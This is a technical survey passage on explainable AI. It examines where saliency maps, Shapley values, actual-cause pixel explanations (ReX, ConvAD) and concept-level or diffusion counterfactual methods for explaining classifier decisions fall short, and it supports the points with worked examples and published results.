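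Haufe, Wilming and colleagues give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024). Suppose that a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and that blood pressure normally rises with age. A good model will use age to correct the blood pressure reading, so age will get a high importance score. A doctor who concludes that older patients are at greater risk will be wrong.

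Looking only at the highest scores doesn't help either. In a more general version of the example, the disturbances in the two measurements are correlated but not identical. If the correlation is 0.8 and the disturbance in x₁ is three times as large as that in x₂, the best model gives x₂ 2.4 times as much weight as x₁. Common faithfulness tests, which remove a feature and check whether predictions get worse, also count x₂ as important.

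Haufe and colleagues propose that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. They argue that a method that breaks this rule cannot reliably help people find scientific associations, choose treatments or diagnose faults in a model. Their argument is convincing for science and treatment, but less so for diagnosing faults. If the sensor that measures x₂ breaks and reports zero, the output in the example jumps from 1 to 4, and an engineer would want to know that the model depends on x₂. An auditor, however, could not tell from the score whether a hiring model that gives weight to an applicant's sex is exploiting a difference between men and women or correcting another measurement for such a difference.

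Pattern, a method that computes the covariance between each feature and the model's output, does give x₂ a score of zero. It does so because it is more correlational than a saliency map, so the usual complaint that saliency maps are only correlational is backwards in this example. But Pattern can also give a nonzero score to a feature the model ignores. If the model received a third measurement, x₃, equal to the signal, and ignored it, Pattern would give x₃ the same score as x₁, although changing x₃ would never affect the output.

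Suppressors also occur in problems with more than two variables. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that LIME, gradients and several other methods all assigned importance to suppressors in tests on synthetic data. The paper adds that how much suppressors distort explanations in practice is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields.

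### Does the map depend on what the network learned?

Input pixels have causal effects on the output of even an untrained network, so a map of those effects can be accurate without revealing anything about training. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) therefore tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one check, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. In another, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

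Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially when the network's layers were randomized. Guided backpropagation, a variant that sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network, produced almost the same maps however many layers were random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. The results for integrated gradients depended on the measure. Outlines of the object remained visible, but the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost immediately when the comparison included the sign of each score.

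Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of pictures confounds this test. A handwritten digit on a blank background is the only thing in the picture, so a correct map might highlight it for both a trained and an untrained network. They designed tasks where the two maps should differ. In one, each picture combined two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both objects for an untrained network and only the relevant one for the trained network. Its maps therefore do depend on the weights, but on ordinary pictures of single objects a viewer may still be unable to tell the maps for a trained network from those for a random one.

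Passing the check isn't strong evidence either. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that maps of pure noise get close to the best possible score, because two unrelated noise patterns have almost nothing in common. Gradient maps are noisy, which helps them pass. Binder and colleagues also point out that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the grass in a picture, the random layers above them can't either, so a faithful map should leave the grass dark before and after the randomisation. In their occlusion tests, guided backpropagation clearly did better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients.

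Researchers still use the check, with mixed results. In *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop diseases, randomising only the final classifier lowered the rank correlation between old and new maps to 0.39 for Grad-CAM, but only to 0.75 for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of a picture. The choice of similarity measure can reverse the result. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after full randomisation, which suggests that it had hardly changed. But the overlap between its highest-scoring tenth of patches and the original map's was only 0.109, about what chance would produce.

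### What a score reveals about nearby inputs

Even if a saliency map depends on the trained weights, it may not show whether slightly raising a feature would raise or lower the output. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, later published in PNAS), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove that some popular methods cannot reliably determine this.

Their theorem applies to methods with two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP (a method based on Shapley values) have both.

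Two models that each have a single feature show the problem. The feature is 1 in the actual input and 0 in the baseline. In the first model, the output equals the feature. In the second, the output rises from 0 to 1.5 as the feature goes from 0 to 0.75, then falls to 1 as the feature reaches 1. Both outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input, so any attribution method that satisfies completeness gives the feature a score of 1 in both models. Yet a slight increase in the feature raises the first output and lowers the second.

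The theorem generalises this under two further conditions. The baseline must include values of the feature outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour in question near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour further away, as large enough neural networks can. Under these conditions, any rule that uses the feature's score to tell apart two behaviours near the input, such as rising and falling, is no better than tossing a coin, because its worst-case rates of correct answers for the two behaviours add up to at most 1.

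This theorem is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's description of it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. It does not cover the plain gradient, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove detects whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. It also concerns the worst case over all models in the class, so the methods it covers might work better on trained networks.

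The researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and compared the saliency scores with the effect of changing one feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. Each image feature was a single pixel, so the image results don't show that the maps fail to find important regions.

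Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking a precise question and running the network on many altered inputs to answer it. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check, with over 90% sensitivity, whether changing ten pixels by 5% moves the output by more than 1%, if the output never changes too steeply. This takes a lot of computation for one question about ten pixels, but the answer comes with a guarantee.

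### Which class does the map explain?

A classifier computes a score for every class, so one picture has a separate map for "husky" and for "shih-tzu". Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested how much these maps differ. For each correctly classified picture, they made maps for the network's two most probable classes and compared the top 5% of pixels in each. They tested whether the typical overlap was below 50%. This is a lenient standard, because two random selections would share about 5% of their pixels.

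They tested Grad-CAM and four related methods on four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In 10 of the 20 combinations, they could not show that the overlap was below 50%. Grad-CAM failed on three of the four networks. All five methods passed on DenseNet, but four failed when the researchers computed the maps from a different layer. The study covers only the Grad-CAM family, so it does not show that gradients or occlusion have the same problem.

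The two maps can overlap heavily without either being wrong. If a dog's head raises the husky score and the shih-tzu score by 5 points each, it belongs in both maps but contributes nothing to the choice between the breeds. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, distinguish "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" and note that most saliency methods address only the first question. To address the second, a user can compute a gradient or an occlusion effect for the difference between the two scores. Williamson and colleagues' own method, CASE, which passed on all four networks, instead removes the part of the husky gradient that is shared with the three classes the network most often confuses with huskies.

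### Evidence that is missing from the picture

A network may also recognise an Irish setter partly because it detects no spaniel features. Hesse and colleagues say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the picture lowers the neuron's activation. An ordinary saliency map of the setter cannot highlight a spaniel's snout, because the picture doesn't contain one. Occlusion only covers what is already in the picture, and changing pixels one at a time does not add a snout.

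To test whether real networks use absences, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 pictures that most strongly activated each channel in a network's last main layer. They pasted a small patch into a corner of each picture and measured the activation again. In ResNet-50, the average activation was 0.18 without a patch and 0.16 with a random one. It fell to 0.03 with patches chosen because they activated the channel least. In VGG19, another image classifier, the corresponding values were 2.98, 2.68 and 0.94. Because random patches lowered the activation much less, the networks were probably not just reacting to an odd-looking corner.

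As a remedy, Hesse and colleagues propose computing the map for "setter" on pictures of other breeds as well. A spaniel's snout can then receive a negative score.

They show why this matters with pictures of skin lesions. In their training data, every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it and no malignant lesion did, so a network could classify the pictures by the patch alone. An existing correction penalises the network during training whenever the patch contributes to the "benign" score. After this correction, the network correctly classified only 17% of malignant lesions when they added a patch, because it had learned to treat a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. When they also penalised the patch's effect on the "malignant" score, this rose to 43%. The same network recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch, so the improved correction left much of the bias in place.

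## How can interventions on the input explain a decision?

The result of a gradient or an occlusion test depends on the rest of the input, and it can mislead when features act together or can replace one another. Researchers have used causal theory to choose interventions more carefully. Some average the effect of one input over many cases, others divide the credit for an output among all the inputs, and others search for a small part of the input that is enough to produce the decision.

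### The average effect of one input

Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, treat a trained network as an SCM. Each neuron is a variable, and its parents are the neurons that feed into it. Substituting the formulas for the hidden neurons into one another leaves a smaller SCM that contains only inputs and outputs. The average causal effect (ACE) on the output y of setting input xᵢ to the value α is

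ACE = E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] − baseline

The baseline is the average of E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] over the range of xᵢ, with every value equally likely. The ACE is therefore positive if setting xᵢ to α gives a higher expected output than this average.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues use the function f = ab to argue against integrated gradients. With a baseline of a = b = 2, that method scores a at about 3.5 for the input (3, 5) and about 51 for the input (3, 100), although a is 3 in both. The ACE of a = 3 is the same for both inputs because it averages over b. However, raising a from 2 to 3 does add 5 to the output when b = 5 and 100 when b = 100. The ACE describes how the network uses a in general, which may not explain a single decision in the way someone wants.

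Computing the average exactly would mean running the network on the whole dataset for every value of α. Chattopadhyay and colleagues instead use an approximation around the average input μ, with its i-th entry set to α:

E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Σⱼₖ (∂²f / ∂xⱼ∂xₖ) Cov(xⱼ, xₖ)

The intervention sets every covariance that involves xᵢ to zero and leaves the others as they are in the data. For example, for f = x₁ + x₂x₃ and do(x₁ = α), the formula gives the exact result, α + μ₂μ₃ + Cov(x₂, x₃). A polynomial fitted to the results for several values of α then gives the effect of any other value without running the network again.

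In one test, they trained a recurrent network on sequences in which only the first three numbers determine the class. Integrated gradients gave the third number a score of 0.2, and the causal method gave it zero. The network had evidently learned to ignore the third number, even though it helps determine the class, because replacing it with noise changed none of the network's predictions on a million test sequences. Replacing the first number changed 1,956 predictions and replacing the second changed 9. Yet in their example, the second number has a higher causal score than the first, 0.72 against 0.48. These results can differ because a number can affect the network's output without changing the predicted class.

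Chattopadhyay and colleagues also applied the method to the decoder of a VAE trained on handwritten digits, where the inputs are latent variables and the outputs are pixels. For the digit 8, one latent variable controlled rotation, another controlled size, and the other eight had no visible effect.

The method assumes that the inputs do not cause one another, although they may have common causes. The researchers argue that somebody can paint over one spot in a picture without changing the pixels around it. The assumption fails for recurrent networks that use their own predictions as later inputs, so the researchers rerun these networks from the point of the intervention. It also fails for many tables of data, where one column, such as age, may affect another, such as education.

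*Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) extends the method to such data by separating two effects. The direct effect of x₁ is the change in the output when x₁ changes but the inputs it causes keep their baseline values. The indirect effect is the change in the output when x₁ keeps its baseline value but those inputs change as if x₁ had changed. If the output is f = x₂ and x₂ copies x₁, raising x₁ from 0 to 1 has a direct effect of 0 and an indirect effect of 1. The paper describes the total effect as the sum of the two, which is correct here but not in general. If f = x₁x₂ instead, the total effect is 1 but the direct and indirect effects are both 0, because each calculation leaves one factor at zero.

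### Shapley values and the features left out

To calculate the Shapley values of a prediction, one reveals the input features one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in the expected output. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of features, S runs over all sets of features that leave out i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The scores satisfy completeness and are linear in v. A feature that never changes v gets zero, and two features that always change v equally get equal scores. No other way of dividing the credit has all these properties.

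But a network cannot run with missing inputs, so the user has to decide how to fill them in. Marginal sampling takes the missing values from randomly chosen examples in the data, regardless of the known features. Conditional sampling takes them from examples that match the known features. These are, respectively, the interventional and observational versions from the tests on loans and leukaemia. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) introduced causal Shapley values, which use E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]. They set the known features by intervention in a causal model of the world and let the other features respond.

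These choices can lead to very different scores. Suppose that f = x₂, the input is (1, 1), both features average 0, and x₂ always equals x₁ in the data. Then v is 0 when neither feature is known and 1 when both are. It is also 1 when only x₂ is known, because the model uses nothing else. The two Shapley values are therefore

φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − 0] + ½[1 − 1] = ½v({1})

φ₂ = 1 − φ₁

and everything depends on v({1}), the expected output when only x₁ is known. Marginal sampling draws x₂ at random, which gives an average of 0. Conditional sampling uses only examples with x₁ = 1, where x₂ is also 1. In the causal version, setting x₁ to 1 changes x₂ only if x₁ causes x₂.

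In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) propose another version, which averages only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. If x₁ causes x₂, x₁ comes first and gets all the credit.

| Method | v({1}) | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Causal, if x₁ causes x₂ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Causal, if x₂ causes x₁ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
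| Causal, if a third variable causes both | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Asymmetric, with x₁ before x₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The model is the same in every row. Raskutti and colleagues point out that even the meaning of a zero depends entirely on the choice of v. In the marginal row, x₁ gets zero because the model ignores it, while in the causal rows it gets zero because changing x₁ in the world would not change x₂.

### Intervening on the model or on the world

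Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that marginal sampling is already the correct intervention. They distinguish the true features of a person or object from the numbers that somebody enters into the algorithm. The two are normally equal, but changing the number for a person's age in a file does not change the number for education, even if age affects education in the world. The other inputs therefore keep their usual joint distribution:

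E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Here Y is the algorithm's output. The right-hand side is marginal sampling, which requires only the causal knowledge that the inputs cause the output.

SHAP's developers had presented marginal sampling as a convenient approximation to conditional sampling, and other researchers were trying to approximate it more closely. Janzing and colleagues considered these efforts a step in the wrong direction, because conditional sampling can give credit to a feature that the model never uses, like x₁ in the table.

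They also ran tests on linear models, taking a feature's true contribution to be its weight times its distance from the average. Marginal sampling came closer to these values than conditional sampling did. This result adds little to the argument, because for a linear model the marginal Shapley value equals that product by definition.

Frye and colleagues object that marginal sampling can create inputs unlike any in the training data, such as a census record that combines "never married" with "husband". They use conditional sampling instead and add causal knowledge by restricting the order of the features.

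Asymmetric Shapley values were tested on a network that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it was placed before features such as occupation and working hours in the causal ordering, and it helps to predict them.

In simulated university admissions, asymmetric Shapley values measured whether gender still mattered once the applicant's choice of department was known, by adding department before gender when calculating each feature's contribution. Gender's score was about zero when admission depended only on department and test score, and above zero when men also benefited from unrecorded referrals. Ordinary Shapley values could not distinguish the two cases.

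Heskes and colleagues criticise both approaches. Marginal values leave out the effects a feature has through other features. Asymmetric values with conditional sampling can give x₁ credit for its correlation with x₂ even when a third variable causes both. They can also change abruptly when the user declares a causal order, even if the causal link has zero strength. Suppose a network outputs 1 when two independent yes-or-no features differ and 0 when they match. For an output of 1, each feature has a Shapley value of ¼. If the user declares that x₁ comes before x₂, the values become 0 for x₁ and ½ for x₂.

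Heskes and colleagues' main example is a model of daily bicycle rentals in Washington. The temperature was about 13 degrees on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal Shapley values explained both predictions in nearly the same way, mostly by temperature. But 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December. When they specified that season affects the weather, the causal Shapley values attributed the predictions to both season and temperature, and the explanations for the two days differed.

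The two sides answer different questions. An engineer who wants to know how a broken thermometer would affect the prediction needs the marginal version, because the fault changes the temperature reading without changing the season. Someone who asks how the prediction would differ in another season needs effects that pass through the world's causal graph. Conditional values by themselves measure evidence, meaning how much learning a feature's value changes what an observer expects the model to output.

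Heskes and colleagues partly reconcile the two by splitting each causal score into a direct and an indirect part. In the row where x₁ causes x₂, the whole 0.5 for x₁ is indirect, which shows that the model itself does not use x₁. The split is more informative than a single score, but only if the causal graph is right.

### Where the causal graph comes from

The models "x₁ causes x₂" and "x₂ causes x₁" fit the same observations but give different scores in the table, so data alone cannot show which scores are right. Heskes and colleagues therefore ask the user for a rough causal order of the features. If several features share a place in that order, the user must also say whether they influence one another or have a hidden common cause. The software package *shapr* (2025) requires the same information.

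*Causal SHAP* (2025) instead estimates the graph from data with the PC algorithm, which tests for conditional independences and usually leaves the direction of some arrows undecided. The method also weights each score by the feature's estimated effect on the real outcome, so a low score may mean that the model uses the feature little or that the feature has little effect on the real outcome.

*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) assumes the causal graph is known and warns that errors in it affect the results. Frye and colleagues advise users to have an expert check any causal relation before relying on it.

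Causal graphs are also hard to apply to images because, as *cc-Shapley* (2026) notes, a graph's variables must mean the same thing throughout the dataset. A pixel may show a lamp in one image and a wall in the next, so one would first have to recover factors such as the lamp's position, which is the difficult task of causal representation learning.

### Actual causes

Shapley values can spread credit over thousands of pixels without identifying a set that would have been enough for the decision. Actual causation concerns which particular events caused another event. The simplest test is whether the outcome would have happened without the event in question, but *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) gives two standard examples where this test fails. In the first, two arsonists each drop a match and either match is enough to start the fire, so removing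 one match would not have prevented it. In the second, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits first, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later if she hadn't thrown. Occlusion fails in the same way when a network can recognise a bus by either of two wheels, because covering one wheel doesn't change the classification.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition that handles such cases. In Halpern's modified version from 2015, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome under three conditions:

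- X = x and the outcome both actually happened.
- Some change to X would have prevented the outcome, if certain other variables had kept their actual values.
- No smaller part of X meets the second condition.

If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, the bottle would survive without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause. In the fire example, the two matches together are the cause, and each match is part of that cause.

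### How ReX searches a picture

Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) apply this theory to pictures in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, using a tool called ReX. Their causal model has a yes-or-no variable for whether each pixel is visible or masked with a fixed colour, and another for whether the classifier still gives its original answer. An explanation is a set of pixels that restores the original answer when all other pixels are masked, with no pixel that could be removed without losing that answer. A picture may have several such sets of different sizes.

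A pixel's responsibility is 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest explanation that contains it. If no explanation contains the pixel, its responsibility is 0. ReX starts with larger parts of the picture instead of single pixels. Suppose that part A is enough for the answer "bus", that B and C are enough only together, and that D never helps. A has a responsibility of 1, B and C have ½ each, and D has 0.

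Finding exact explanations is intractable, so ReX approximates them. It cuts the picture at random into four rectangles and runs the classifier with every combination of them visible. It then divides the rectangles with high responsibility into four again, and continues until the pieces have fewer than ten pixels or all have the same responsibility. If the classifier gives its original answer only when two rectangles are both visible, ReX keeps one visible while it divides the other. By default, it repeats this process from 20 random starting cuts and averages the results into a map. Finally, it masks the whole picture and uncovers pixels in order of responsibility, highest first, until the classifier gives its original answer again.

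In a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of it, the map had peaks on both sides of the person. The rear tyre alone was enough to produce the label "bus", but the front tyre was enough only with a small piece of the rear one.

On several standard datasets, ReX's explanations covered 3% to 5% of the picture on average, less than those of any other black-box tool that Chockler and colleagues tested. Because ReX is designed to minimise the size of its explanations, this is better evidence that the search works than that the explanations are useful. ReX also did better than the other tools at ranking pixels so that uncovering them in order quickly raises the classifier's confidence.

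### Sufficient, necessary and complete explanations

Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, distinguish several kinds of pixel set. With a sufficient set, the classifier still assigns the original class when all other pixels are masked. With a necessary set, masking those pixels in the original image changes the class. A complete set meets both conditions. In each case, no smaller part of the set meets the same requirements.

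Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, the actual cause of the original classification is a necessary set, because masking it prevents that classification. A sufficient set is an actual cause of the fully masked picture *not* getting the original class, because uncovering the set would restore that class. ReX's standard output is a sufficient set, so it shows what is enough for the classification "ladybug" but not what the classification of the original picture depended on.

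Sufficient sets can also be fragile. Kelly and Chockler found a set of pixels that was enough for a network to classify a photograph as a ladybug, but when they uncovered a few more pixels of the same photograph (the paper says both 10 and 20), the network classified it as a newt.

The network's confidence may also be very low, because a class only has to score higher than the others to be chosen. A network classified one photograph as a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6, but with only a sufficient set visible, its confidence was 0.04. With a complete set visible, it rose to 0.76, and masking that set changed the classification to "toilet seat". Kelly and Chockler had to uncover 82% of the picture to return the confidence to 0.6. The additional pixels, which they call adjustment pixels, lowered the confidence in this case.

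They compared ReX with LIME and Grad-CAM on three networks and three datasets. Each method ranked the pixels, and the same procedure then extracted the sets. These are the average sizes as a share of the picture:

| Ranking | Sufficient set | Complete set with the original confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ReX | 4% | 53% |
| LIME | 14% | 54% |
| Grad-CAM | 5% on ResNet50, 61% on Swin_t | 59% |

ReX has a clear advantage when a set only has to be sufficient, but almost none when the set must also be necessary and reproduce the original confidence. Such a set takes up more than half of the picture with any of the three rankings. The small patches in ReX's explanations therefore leave out much of what determines the network's confidence.

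### Pixels and masks

ReX treats pixels as causally independent, which Chockler and colleagues argue is accurate and not just convenient. Neighbouring pixels are correlated because they show the same objects, but covering some of them does not change the others, and a photograph with something in front of its subject is still a valid photograph. This is essentially Janzing and colleagues' argument applied to pictures, and it is correct for interventions on an image file.

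The assumption that inputs do not affect one another may fail for other kinds of input. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) applies the modified definition to inputs that do. If f = x₂ and x₁ causes x₂, then x₁ is also an actual cause of the output, but if the inputs were independent, only x₂ would be. The dispute about Shapley values similarly concerns whether to credit an input that the function does not use directly.

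Causal independence also does not make pixels meaningful. ReX can find that a patch of dark pixels is enough for the classifier to output "bus", but a person has to recognise the patch as a tyre. Masking the patch cannot separate the effects of its shape and colour, which would require changing one while keeping the other.

ReX also shares occlusion's problem of testing the network on pictures unlike its training data. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), which uses ReX, concedes that this applies to virtually every masked picture the tool creates. Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, show how much the mask can matter. They used several masking values to explain why a network classified a picture as an ibex, a wild goat. With each value, they found a set of pixels that the network classified as an ibex, but none of the sets included any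 part of the animal. The network may have learned to associate the background with ibexes, or the mask itself may have contributed to the answer.

Their alternative, ConvAD, switches off parts of the network instead of masking the picture. It sets the activations for the excluded regions to zero before the network combines information from neighbouring regions. For the ibex, the resulting explanation did include part of the animal.

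Chanchal and colleagues tested ConvAD on three networks with 150 pictures from each of three datasets. They pasted each explanation onto 100 plain backgrounds and counted how often the network still gave the original class. On average, ConvAD's explanations were 30% to 40% more robust than those of the other methods. Its explanations also transferred better from one network to another.

ConvAD requires access to the network's internal layers and so far works only for convolutional networks. Some information from excluded regions can still leak through near their edges. A layer full of zeros may also differ from the later layers' training inputs as much as a grey square differs from the first layer's, and these tests do not measure that difference.

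When Chanchal and colleagues pasted the explanations onto other photographs instead of plain backgrounds, even ConvAD's explanations were much less robust. With explanations chosen to keep at least 90% of the original confidence, the network still predicted the original class only about 20% of the time. On a plain background, the network's scores for all classes are nearly equal, so a small patch can decide the result. Another photograph contains strong evidence for a different class, and pixels that were sufficient on their own often don't outweigh it.

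## How can changing a concept explain a decision?

A concept is a property that people can name, such as a smile. To test whether a smile raised a model's score, someone has to change the smile and leave the rest of the face alone. Masking the pixels around the mouth doesn't do this, because it removes the smile, the lipstick and the shape of the mouth together. Heat maps are similarly limited. *Explaining in Style* (2021) points out that they can show where a picture would have to change but not how, and that they work poorly for properties such as size and colour.

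### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the causal concept effect of a yes-or-no concept C on a classifier f as

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here I is a picture produced from concepts and noise. The intervention sets the concept C before the picture is produced and leaves the other concepts unchanged. The effect is an average over many pictures, so it describes the classifier in general and not one decision.

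An observed difference compares pictures that happen to have the concept with pictures that don't, instead of setting the concept with the do-operator. Suppose that a classifier's score is 0.2 + 0.6 × smile, where smile is 1 or 0, and that 80% of the long-haired people in the data smile but only 20% of the short-haired people do. The average score is 0.68 for long-haired people and 0.32 for short-haired people, a difference of 0.36. But giving somebody long hair without changing the smile would not change the score, so the causal concept effect of long hair is 0, while that of smiling is 0.6.

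Goyal and colleagues show the same thing with a network trained to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical bars were red. The network learned to ignore colour, so recolouring the bars did not change its answers. An earlier method, TCAV, nevertheless gave colour the highest possible score, 1. TCAV finds a direction in the network's activations that separates pictures with a concept from pictures without it, then counts how often a small step in that direction raises the class score. The step is an intervention, but TCAV learns the direction from correlated data, so its direction for "red" may have partly represented "horizontal".

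### Drawing the changed picture

Recolouring a bar is easy, but removing a smile from a photograph requires a generator. Goyal and colleagues use a VAE whose decoder receives the class label and the concept as well as a latent code. One version of their method draws random codes and decodes each one twice, with and without the concept. The other encodes a real picture and decodes the result with the concept switched, so it can also explain decisions about individual pictures. Neither version uses a causal graph of the world.

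They tested both where they could calculate the true effect, by recolouring bars or by pasting an object into photographs of bathrooms and showers. The percentages show how many pictures in each class had the concept:

| Training data | True effect | Random codes | Encoded pictures | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bars, 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Red bars, 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
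| Red bars, 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Pasted object, 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |

Estimates from random codes were good, but those from encoded pictures were much too low whenever the effect was large, perhaps because the code still contained the old colour and the new one only partly affected the decoder's output.

The true effect isn't known for real faces, so Goyal and colleagues compared their results with those from StarGAN, another image generator, and found them similar for blond hair. This is weaker evidence, since two generators that learn from photographs can make the same mistake.

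The most worrying mistake would be for the generator to learn the correlation that the method is supposed to remove. If it draws smiles on 80% of long-haired faces and 20% of short-haired ones, the estimated effect of hair is 0.36, exactly the observed difference. Goyal and colleagues warn that their VAE might similarly draw cars when it should draw bicycles. They suggest two checks. Changing the class label should have a large effect, and on coloured digits the effect was 0.152 out of a maximum of 0.2. Changing a meaningless random label should have almost no effect, and the effect was 0.003. A generator can pass both checks and still mix hair with smiles, so the method needs a coordinate that changes only hair, which disentanglement research tries to provide.

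### Factors that nobody has labelled

A conditional generator also needs labels for the concept. O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, avoid this by training a VAE to find factors that matter to the classifier. They divide its latent variables into α, which should influence the classifier's output Y, and β, which covers the rest of the picture. Training looks for the generator g that maximises

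C(α, Y) + λ · D(p(g(α, β)), p(X))

D measures how closely the generated pictures match the distribution of real ones, and λ sets its weight. C is the information flow from α to Y, which measures how strongly setting α affects Y. In this model the factors are independent and have no causes, so setting α to a value gives the same distribution of Y as observing that value. Information flow therefore equals mutual information, a statistical quantity that is easier to estimate. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues note that mutual information is not a causal measure in general.

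One explanation of a classifier of handwritten 3s and 8s used one variable called α and seven called β. Changing α opened or closed the loops that distinguish the digits, and the classifier's answer changed with them. The β variables altered the slant and thickness of the strokes without changing the answer.

The method uses no causal graph of the world, and its factors are independent, so changing one never changes another. The factors also need not match concepts. For normally distributed data and a simple linear classifier, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues prove that a single α aligns with the direction the classifier uses. If a classifier relied on 0.6 × pendulum + 0.8 × lamp, α would be the mixed coordinate w₁ from the rotation example. This would correctly describe the classifier, but a reader would see the pendulum and the lamp move together and could not tell how much each mattered.

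StylEx, the method in *Explaining in Style*, starts from StyleGAN2, an image generator whose "style" coordinates often control single visible attributes. Its developers add an encoder, so that it can change real pictures, and tie the generator to the classifier C in two ways. The generator receives the classifier's output as an input, and the loss includes

KL(C(x′) ‖ C(x))

which penalises a reconstruction x′ that the classifier treats differently from the original x. After training, a search procedure raises and lowers each style coordinate in many pictures. It keeps the coordinate that most increases the average score for the target class, sets aside the pictures for which that change is enough, and repeats the search on the others. For a classifier of cats and dogs, it found attributes such as an open mouth, the shape of the eyes and drooping ears.

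The developers then measured how often changing up to ten attributes reversed the classifier's decision, with and without the two ties to the classifier:

| Classifier | With | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Retinal disease | 100% | 0% |
| Sick or healthy leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% |
| Cat or dog | 25.0% | 15.7% |
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% |

Without these ties, the generator produced only images of healthy retinas. Because it had never learned to generate the disease, no coordinate could show what the classifier was responding to when it recognised the disease.

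StylEx has no causal graph, so if one coordinate adds both wrinkles and grey hair, the reader cannot tell whether the generator has captured an effect of ageing or mixed two attributes.

### Searching for a picture with a different answer

Diffusion-based methods usually start from the decision instead of a concept. They look for a realistic picture, close to the original, that the classifier puts in a different class. DiME, which *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) introduced, adds noise to the original and then removes it step by step. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) gives the gradient that guides each step:

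λ_c∇L_c + λ₁∇L₁ + λ_p∇L_perc

The first term moves the picture towards the new class, the second keeps its pixels close to the original, and the third preserves its general appearance. DiME runs a whole second diffusion process at each step to give the classifier a clean picture. The faster method estimates the clean picture in one calculation, but *FiRe* (2026) notes that errors in this estimate can make the classifier's gradients unstable. *MaskDiME* (2026) uses those gradients to confine the changes to relevant regions.

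With these methods, the reader has to compare the two pictures and name the concept that changed. The methods have no causal graph, and the smallest change is not always the most informative. The DiME paper found that the usual test of whether an edit is small conflicts with detecting spurious correlations. If a smile classifier also relies on make-up, for example, an edit that changes both the smile and the make-up reveals the problem, but it scores worse on the test because it changes more attributes.

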